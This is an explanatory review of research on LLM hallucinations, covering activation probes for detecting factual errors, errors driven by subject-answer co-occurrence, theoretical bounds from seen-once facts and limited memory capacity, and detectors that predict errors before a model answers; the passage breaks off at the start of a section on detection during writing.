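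When models gave wrong answers about films and songs, they tended to be more confident if more articles mentioned both the subject and the answer. The rank correlations, adjusted for how well known the subject and answer were, ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 across six models. They were close to zero for basketball players, who are seldom mentioned in the same article as any city. The correlations were about as high in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as in the 7-billion-parameter version.

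### Measuring how much an answer depends on the subject

A count of joint mentions can't show whether the model used the link when it answered. Cheang and colleagues tested this directly in two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The birthplace examples illustrate the idea but were not part of the test. LLaMA answered 3,506 prompts correctly, or 29%.

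They then ran the prompts again while blocking attention from the subject's name, so that later tokens could not read any information from it. If an answer depends on what the model holds about the person, this should greatly change the probabilities for the next token. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

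Here $t$ runs over the vocabulary and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. With this logarithm, the divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both $P$ and $Q$. For a simple example, we can treat all tokens other than the answer as one alternative. If blocking Obama's name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.40. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name cuts the probability of "Portland" from 10% to 8%, it is less than 0.001.

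Cheang and colleagues labelled an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. About one in six of LLaMA's errors was associated (1,406, compared with 7,381 unassociated).

That share depends heavily on the threshold. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers presumably fall below that average. The unassociated group may therefore include errors that rely on the subject as much as many correct answers do. The test can also count an error as associated when the model knows nothing about the subject. For example, a model that has never encountered a certain Giovanni Rossi may still guess an Italian name for his father. Blocking "Giovanni Rossi" would remove the basis for that guess, so the error might count as associated.

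Associated errors were much more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views.

| LLaMA's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors, so most errors were unassociated even for the most popular people. But users mostly ask about well-known subjects, so they probably see associated errors more often than the overall figure of one in six suggests.

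### Which errors can a probe detect?

Cheang and colleagues next tested several signals on the two types of error separately. For each type, they trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tested the probability of the answer and the subject's page views, neither of which requires activations. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated errors against correct answers | Associated errors against correct answers |
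|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

In Mistral, the best probe also scored much lower on associated errors (0.63) than on unassociated ones (0.92). Checking whether the model repeated its answer over five attempts gave a similar gap in LLaMA (0.62 and 0.84). At a moderate threshold, the best LLaMA probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

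The activations suggest why. By layer 25 of LLaMA's 32, the last-token vectors for the unassociated cases were still fairly similar, with an average cosine of about 0.5, because the prompts share most of their wording and little information about the person had arrived to make the vectors differ. For correct answers and associated errors, the average cosine had fallen to about 0.2, because each vector contained a lot of information about a particular person. A probe can learn to recognise the absence of such information, but associated errors don't seem to share a comparable pattern.

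Training the model to decline questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so the training did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

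Training on associated errors instead barely helped, since the model then declined to answer only 33% of new questions of that type. The fine-tuning was light, with one pass over the examples that updated only a small set of added weights. More training might raise the figure, but the model would still need some internal difference to learn from.

### How much of the result comes from the labels?

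Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors because these errors depend on attention to the subject, as correct answers tend to, so it is unsurprising that information flows from the subject in a similar way in both groups. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer evidence from separate interventions. They corrupted the activations at the subject's name or at the last token, one layer at a time. Corrupting either had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and much smaller effects on unassociated errors.

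These interventions are only partly independent of the labels. Corrupting the activations at the subject's name matters mainly because later tokens receive information from them through attention, and the labelling test had already blocked that attention. The labels probably also depend on confidence. Blocking attention to the subject can't change the output as much when the model spreads its probability thinly over many answers as when one answer has 80%. Selecting errors where the output changes a lot will therefore tend to select confident ones, which may be why the probability of the answer was useless for detecting them.

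The length of the vectors at the subject's name is better evidence, because measuring it requires no intervention. The vectors were nearly the same length for associated errors and correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers. A more direct check would apply the same threshold to the correct answers. If the probes mainly detect reliance on the subject, they should also be poor at distinguishing unassociated errors from correct answers that depend little on the subject.

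Even so, the low detection scores are not circular, because Cheang and colleagues did not use the probes to assign the labels. The experiment still identified a sizeable group of errors that the probes mostly miss.

The probes do detect some of these errors. Their score of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. This fits the paper's claim that activations "mainly" reflect recall, but not a stronger claim that they contain no information about correctness. However, as with KEEN, the score may partly reflect which types of question the model usually answers correctly, rather than whether a particular answer is true.

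### Planting a misleading association

Controlled training avoids the difficulty of working out which association a model used. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname could predict a detail such as the birthplace. Each person's detail matched the one assigned to their surname with probability $\rho$ and was otherwise random. The biographies contained no errors, and only the strength of the correlation varied.

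When $\rho$ was 0, some methods detected hallucinations well. As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, all of them became much worse, including a linear probe on the best layer. The same happened when the team trained SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the biographies. Training the models to decline questions about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters were no better than models with 100 million.

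With $\rho$ at 0.9, a guess from the surname is right at least nine times in ten, so high confidence in it is reasonable. The detectors had difficulty distinguishing a good guess from knowledge of the person. Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified type of model. Even if the model fits every training example exactly, it will be almost as confident about new cases that follow a strong correlation as about those it has learned. A confidence threshold then catches only invented answers that follow no pattern.

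The test for the same effect in larger models used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Among Wikipedia articles that mention the subject or the model's answer, it measured the share that mention both. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detection methods got worse as this share rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group of answers with the highest shares. The measure covers correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it can't isolate misleading links, but the pattern agrees with the controlled experiment.

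### Do activations encode truth or recall?

Other researchers have concluded that activations do contain information about whether an answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that this information is strongest at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe at those tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best method based on output probabilities.

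These scores conflict less with the results of Cheang and colleagues than they appear to. If a share $p$ of the errors in a test are associated, a single detector's overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = p \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{associated}} + (1-p)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}}$$

If a third of the errors in a test were associated, LLaMA's scores of 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for the others would give an overall score of 0.85. This is only a rough comparison because the models and questions differ, but a detector can have a high overall score and still be poor at detecting associated errors.

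Orgad and colleagues report a similar weakness in their results. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes' AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for detecting when a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for detecting when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These repeated errors may not all come from an association with the subject, but errors that do should often repeat in this way.

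Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task was seldom better on another than the output probabilities, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models encode several task-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found better transfer between factual topics. They read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Using TriviaQA questions, they computed the direction from the average activations for questions the model got wrong to the average for those it got right. Without further training, this direction predicted which answers would be correct on new topics in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.73–0.88 for questions about which country a city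 is in and 0.68–0.83 for the birth years of notable people, but 0.50–0.60 for a set of mathematical word problems.

Most of these results could arise if the direction measures how much the model has stored about a subject. One model's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring errors was the birth year of A. A. Milne, which it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. When a model replied that it didn't know, the question usually had a very low score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent confidence.

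Part of the signal that probes use to detect errors comes from the answer itself rather than from its link to the subject. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect errors in 12 models, then blocked attention from the key words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction in some cases but not in others. Where the prediction didn't change, it usually also stayed the same when the model processed the answer without the question. The subjects were more popular in the cases where the prediction did change, and the model was right more often in those cases.

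Luo and colleagues also took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. In the cases that depended on the question, the probe's classification often changed, so it can detect that an answer doesn't belong to a subject. But a randomly chosen subject rarely has any connection with the answer. The test is like pairing Chicago with Brenda Johnston, and doesn't show whether the probe would detect that Chicago is the wrong answer for Obama's birthplace.

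The strongest evidence against a pure recall account comes from another experiment by Orgad and colleagues, who used their probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including ones where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Some improvement was inevitable on those questions because the most common answer was always wrong. But a probe that measured only how familiar the subject was would give every answer to a question nearly the same score. *Inside-Out*, a study of hidden knowledge, found the same ability to rank a rare correct answer above a common wrong one.

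Cheang and colleagues do not report a test of this kind on associated errors. Their probes appear to read the end of the prompt, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results by probing the answer. For Mistral on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the end of the question to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85. A probe at "Chicago" might therefore do better than 0.69. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* also supports this possibility, since it reports that models store word co-occurrence and true factual associations in different layers. If that also holds for facts learned in pretraining, a probe might be able to detect whether an answer came from co-occurrence or a true factual association.

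The two sides therefore disagree mainly about interpretation. Both sets of results are consistent with one signal that mostly reflects whether the model has relevant information and a weaker one that reflects whether a particular answer fits the question. The weaker signal is the one that matters for errors about familiar subjects.

### Famous athletes and invented titles

Brzezinka's first study of Polish names, from July 2026, also compared familiarity and accuracy for the same people. It used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, and asked the four Bielik models who or what each one was.

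Brzezinka measured how strongly the activity in an MLP layer was concentrated in a few neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one of the two measures is

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This is the inverse participation ratio. The ratio is 0.01 when activity is spread evenly over 100 neurons and 0.1 when it is spread evenly over 10. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares $p_i$. Neither measure requires training on labelled examples.

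To measure accuracy, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another model, Claude, grade them. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. A more lenient scheme did not penalise omissions or answers cut short by the length limit.

| Bielik model | AUROC for famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict grading (of 42) | Fully correct, lenient grading (of 42) |
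|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model could separate famous athletes from invented ones almost as well as the largest, yet it did not describe a single famous athlete correctly five times out of five. Recognising a name therefore doesn't require reliable facts about the person. The table doesn't show that familiarity stops improving with size, because the familiarity scores were so close to 1.0 that they had little room to rise, a point Brzezinka also makes. The strict five-out-of-five counts also understate accuracy somewhat, since the grader made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit.

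Brzezinka checked several other explanations for the familiarity scores. Invented athletes' names tended to have more tokens than famous ones, but token count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68. The measures also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, at 0.97 or higher in every model, so they were not just detecting made-up names. Obscure and invented athletes should be about equally unfamiliar to the models, but the measures still separated them at 0.70 to 0.82, so wording had some effect.

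The wording of the question affected how well a probe worked on a new category. The prompts asked "who is" each person but "what is" each city, and in the 7B model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. Brzezinka then used the same question, "What do you know about…?", for both cities and writers. With that wording, a probe trained on writers separated famous cities from invented ones almost perfectly in all four models. Probes trained on cities still did less well on writers, scoring 0.82 to 0.98.

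Finding the errors about famous athletes was much harder. Where there were enough correct and incorrect cases to compare, probes scored from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models. The highest score came from the 11B model and was based on only nine athletes with errors. Comparing the meanings of the five answers seemed to work better, with scores of up to 0.87, but that test included the obscure and invented athletes. The models nearly always got these athletes wrong, so recognising unfamiliar names would have raised the score.

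In many of their errors, the small models identified the subject correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. This could be an associated error, since text about Lewandowski often mentions titles and trophies. It could also come from a general pattern in short biographies of athletes, which would make it closer to "Portland". Brzezinka did not block attention to the names, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

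## Why would a model with limited memory accept falsehoods as facts?

Models can invent answers even without a misleading association. Zucchet and colleagues trained models on random, error-free biographies, and the models still made up details about people who were not in the training data. Two theories predict errors like these even with perfect training data, one for facts a model has never seen and the other for facts it has seen but may not have enough memory to store.

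### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) discusses arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are an example, because knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another person's.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times. 800 of these statements repeat the birthdays of well-known people, and the other 200 each give the birthday of someone the text mentions only once. We can estimate how often a new statement will be about someone new by removing one of the 1,000 statements at random and checking whether its subject appears in the other 999. There is a 20% chance that it doesn't, so about 20% of new statements should be about people the model has not seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

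A model that imitates its training text well will state birthdays it has never seen about as often as text of that kind does. It can only guess those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appeared once help estimate how many the model has never seen, but they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $\text{sr}$ be the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

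$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If $\text{sr}$ is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with $\delta = 0$ makes errors at least about 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 points and the bound is useless. For large $N$ the bound is nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above $\text{sr}$.

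Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is true. In the judging test, half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A model that has no information about someone's birthday gives all 365 dates the same probability, so its probabilities don't distinguish the true date from the others. If it rejects every date, it gets the true half of the test wrong. They prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test, so nearly every birthday this model states is wrong.

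### What the seen-once bound assumes

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users ask the same kinds of questions as the text answers, and that the facts are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either of the first two assumptions fails. The 2023 version also assumed that no unseen fact is much more likely to come up than the others. According to *Innovation* (2026), without this assumption the bound becomes useless once the training set is large enough.

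The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The bound needs only a weak form of calibration, in which statements the model rates above one particular probability are about as common in its output as in real text. Pretraining encourages this because, if the model gave such statements too much probability overall, scaling down their probabilities would reduce its loss, and training should already have done that.

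Later training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it imitates its training text poorly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, attributes the errors that survive later training largely to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

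*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the theory in simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

This theory doesn't imply that the errors are hard to detect, because a model that could tell which facts it had seen could decline all other questions. The theory also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that models often invent the titles of academic papers, although most real titles appear in several places online. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

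### How much a model can store

Memory is measured in bits. One bit specifies one of two equally likely options, and $\log_2 K$ bits specify one of $K$. In a follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used up to 20 million invented people, with 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers. Specifying these details takes about 47 bits per person. They used how well a trained model predicted the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

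The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, capacity was nearly the same for every design tested, even transformers without MLPs. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Other estimates differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in its own small transformers, so the figure depends on the model and the training.

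At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per parameter. That would leave the 7-billion-parameter model about 350 million bits, enough for the details of some 7 million people. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

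Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculated what happens when a model has more facts than it can store. Suppose there are $N$ possible questions, each with one of $K$ equally likely answers. The model trains on $M$ of them, a share $c = M/N$, and has $B$ bits of memory. Then

$$\text{err} \ge c\,D(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

where $D(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate on the training facts with $r$ bits for each. The second term is the error from guessing on the rest. With ten possible answers, a fact takes 3.3 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If a model has to spread those 160 bits over 50 facts, it must get at least 1% of them wrong. If it has to spread them over 500, it must get at least 65% wrong, when pure guessing would get 90% wrong.

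They also fine-tuned several Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on invented facts, updating only a small set of added weights. Errors on the training facts increased with the number of facts, and adding more weights delayed the increase. The models began to fail on reworded questions sooner than on the original ones. This is good evidence that a model can get a fact wrong because it stored the fact too imprecisely. But it doesn't explain why models give confident false answers when they could forget some facts and decline to answer questions about them.

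### Bloom filters

To avoid inventing facts, a model could decline every question whose answer it hasn't learned. It would then have to distinguish the facts it has learned from all other plausible statements. Computer scientists call this kind of problem membership testing. (Despite the similar name, it is a different problem from membership inference.)

A well-known solution is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom invented in 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the filter applies several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that each turn the item into a seemingly random position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test whether an item is in the set, it checks the same bits. If any is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits.

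A Bloom filter therefore never rejects an item it has stored, but it sometimes accepts one it hasn't stored. Google's Chrome browser used to check web addresses against a Bloom filter of malicious sites, and ran a full check only if the filter reported a match.

Accepting a few wrong items saves a lot of memory. Storing a random 13-digit number exactly takes about 43 bits. A Bloom filter that wrongly accepts 1% of other items needs about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are. The best possible design needs about 6.6 bits ($\log_2 100$).

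### The memory needed for each fact

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats a language model as a filter. Training encodes a set of $n$ facts in the model's weights, and the model uses those weights to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a statement is to be one of the facts. The facts are a random selection from a far larger collection of plausible statements, and every other statement counts as false. This makes the task easier than real question answering, because the model never has to guess about facts it has not seen.

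Let $P$ be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts, and $Q$ the distribution it gives to falsehoods. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. The divergence is zero if facts and falsehoods have the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the scores typical of facts become rarer among falsehoods.

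A simple scheme shows where this memory requirement comes from. If a hash function accepts a random share $q$ of all statements, the chance that it accepts all $n$ facts is $q^n$, so we would have to try about $1/q^n$ hash functions to find one that does. Recording which one worked takes $\log_2(1/q^n)$ bits, which is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact.

Guo and Li then ask what the best scores are under log-loss, a standard measure of error in training. A score of $x$ costs $-\ln x$ if the statement is a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ if it is false, so a confident mistake costs far more than an unsure one. We might expect the best model to give uncertain statements middling scores. In fact, the best solution gives every fact the same high score $x^*$, gives a share $q$ of falsehoods exactly that score too, and gives all other falsehoods a score of zero. If the average losses on facts and falsehoods are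 $\varepsilon_K$ and $\varepsilon_N$, then

$$x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}, \qquad q = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}$$

No fact receives a middling score, so lowering a falsehood's score from, say, 0.4 to zero reduces the loss and takes no extra memory. A falsehood is worth scoring above zero only if the model doesn't have enough memory to separate it from the facts.

The memory per fact is then $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so each extra bit halves the number of falsehoods that get the same score as a fact. Suppose there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. With 10 bits per fact, $q$ is 1 in 1,024, so about 977 of the million get that score. With 15 bits, about 31 do.

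The same arithmetic applies to birthdays. If a model has 10 bits per fact and was not trained on a person's birthday, each of the 365 dates has a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking like a fact. At least one date will look like a fact for about 30% of such people, and a model that searched for an acceptable date would confidently invent a birthday for them. With 15 bits, the share falls to about 1%.

### Random strings and ISBNs

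Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, using 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as facts. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and learned to give high scores to these strings and low scores to other random strings. As predicted, most false strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. In the model with one parameter per fact, the divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses it achieved. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

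These models had very little memory for each fact. In one run, the losses implied a minimum of 1.6 bits per fact. With that much memory, about a third of false strings would look like facts. When the team gave errors on facts more weight in training, the models recalled the facts better but also accepted more falsehoods. When those errors had little weight, the scores of facts and falsehoods both spread out, which the theory doesn't predict. The results also matched the theory less closely when 30% of all possible strings were facts, and the divergence was 40–45% above the minimum.

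They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs looked plausible because they began with four digits from a real one and had a correct check digit. For comparison, the team also used random 13-digit numbers. Over 12 runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the task faster to learn, but the divergence was no closer to the minimum for ISBNs than for random numbers, so pretraining did not reduce the memory needed.

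The fine-tuning updated only 100,000 to 200,000 added weights, which stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits each. In one ISBN run, the model stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even if it had used those bits perfectly, it would have accepted about 9% of the false ISBNs as real.

Guo and Li calculated each minimum from the losses the model reached, so these results mainly test whether the scores have the predicted shape, not how often an ordinary chatbot hallucinates. The models also trained on roughly equal numbers of facts and labelled falsehoods, whereas pretraining text doesn't label which statements are false.

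### Why a stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem

Answering only when the model's score is above some threshold can't help if the scores follow the log-loss solution. The remaining falsehoods then have exactly the same score as the facts, so any threshold that rejects those falsehoods also rejects every fact.

Real scores are less tidy, so a threshold may remove some falsehoods at the cost of some facts. Guo and Li's theorem still limits how good the exchange can be. If a system rejects a share $a$ of facts and accepts a share $b$ of falsehoods, the memory per fact must be at least

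$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}$$

This holds however the system computes the score, because a threshold adds no information about which statements are facts. The table shows the best trade-off the formula allows with 10 bits per fact.

| Share of facts rejected | Falsehoods accepted per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 977 |
| 10% | 315 |
| 25% | 46 |
| 50% | 0.2 |

By this formula, a model that gives up half its facts can reject nearly all falsehoods, but only if it is trained so that it uses about twice as much memory on each fact it keeps. Raising the threshold on a finished model doesn't move memory from one fact to another. If that model's scores follow the log-loss solution, it can do no better than reject half the matching statements at random, which leaves 488 falsehoods per million instead of 0.2.

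Guo and Li also conclude that a model would need unlimited memory to reject every falsehood, unless it also rejected every fact, but this is true only as the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit. With a million possible falsehoods per fact, about 21.4 bits per fact are enough to record exactly which statements are facts. A model that accepts every fact and one falsehood per fact needs 20 bits per fact.

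### Does the limit apply to probes?

Guo and Li do not discuss probes that read activations, so applying the limit to them is an inference. Their definition covers any score that a system computes from the stored weights and the statement it is judging. A model computes its activations from only these, and a probe computes its score from the activations. A probe with a threshold should therefore face the same trade-off between accepting falsehoods and rejecting facts.

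The probe's coefficients are a small exception, because researchers fit them to labelled facts. A probe with 4,096 coefficients of 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. Spread over a million facts, that is less than 0.07 bits per fact, which is too little to make much difference.

However, the limit depends on all the information about the facts stored in the weights, and the model's answers may use only some of it. The result that some falsehoods are indistinguishable from facts applies to the final score of an ideal model. A real model's activations could still distinguish statements that its output doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found something like this when their probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones that the model's output ranked higher. If this reasoning is right, a probe can recover knowledge that the model fails to use, but it can't detect a falsehood if the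 weights store nothing that distinguishes it from a fact.

The same argument applies to comparing several sampled answers or asking the model to check its own work, since both rely on the same weights. Looking facts up is different because the documents supply information that the weights don't have to store.

### How well the theory fits real models

The theorem is about facts with no pattern, but real facts cluster around subjects, so a model can reject many falsehoods using less memory. Suppose it stores 20 facts about each person it knows. With 10 bits per name, or half a bit per fact, it could recognise all but about one in 1,000 unfamiliar names as unfamiliar, then reject every statement about those people. Rejecting false statements about people it does know would take further memory for each fact. This may partly explain why models have such good familiarity signals but still make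 errors about familiar subjects, although nobody has tested the idea.

The theory also counts all falsehoods equally, but people ask about some far more than others. For example, Chicago is a more likely wrong answer for Obama's birthplace than a random town. A model's error rate on real questions could therefore be much higher or lower than $q$.

The greatest uncertainty is how much memory a real model has for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li argue that it is far less than the number of parameters suggests. In their view, models first learn grammar, reasoning and other patterns, because these reduce the training loss more, and only the remaining memory is available for arbitrary facts. They cite an experiment by Pan and others with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. But the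 low accuracy could also be because four appearances are too few to learn from, even if the model has spare memory.

The largest current models seem to have plenty of memory for well-documented facts, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. Limited memory is a more plausible cause of errors about obscure court cases or minor publications. Guo and Li do not estimate how many bits a large pretrained model uses to store facts like these, so their theorem can't yet predict how often such a model will hallucinate.

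## Can these signals be used to flag errors or make a model abstain?

Any detector that relies only on what a model's weights store probably has to reject some true answers to catch more false ones. It can still be useful, and rejecting a true answer matters less if the detector only sends flagged questions to a search engine. Developers could check a question before the model answers it, mark doubtful names while the model writes, or train the model itself to abstain.

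### Before the model answers

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that can work from the question alone. It feeds the model's activations from one middle layer, at every token of the question, into a small transformer that estimates the probability of a correct answer. To create the labels, they had three open models answer questions from four public datasets once each, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with reference answers.

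The detector adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed for a single token, and it can run while the model starts writing. In the system that Bhatnagar and colleagues propose, the user gets the model's answer if the detector's estimate is high. If the estimate is low, the system passes the question to a stronger model or looks the answer up.

They trained another version that also reads the activations for the answer. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B of both versions and of semantic entropy, which has to sample several answers.

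| Questions | Question only | Question and answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| WebQuestions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Letting the detector read the answer as well as the question raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.04 across all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the information it uses is therefore available before the model has written anything. The question-only version gives the same score whether the model goes on to write "Honolulu" or "Chicago", so it is more like KEEN, which predicts accuracy from a subject's name, than like a check on a particular answer.

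These scores are slightly inflated because Bhatnagar and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination. When they fixed the layer and tested the detector on datasets it had not been trained on, the question-only version mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88. The detector transfers well, but this doesn't prove that it measures what the model knows. Questions about obscure subjects are hard for every model, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled questions could learn to recognise them from the wording. Comparing the detector with a classifier that sees only the question text would show how much the activations add.

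Other studies of transfer have mixed results. *FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also predicts whether an answer will be wrong before the model writes it, and reuses the probe across models to reduce development work. But *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that, in two open models, earlier findings about truthfulness in activations held up only partly and were hard to extend to statements the models generated themselves.

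Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their detector to catch errors that come from missing knowledge. They say it can't catch mistakes in reasoning or errors the model learned from false training text.

### While the model writes

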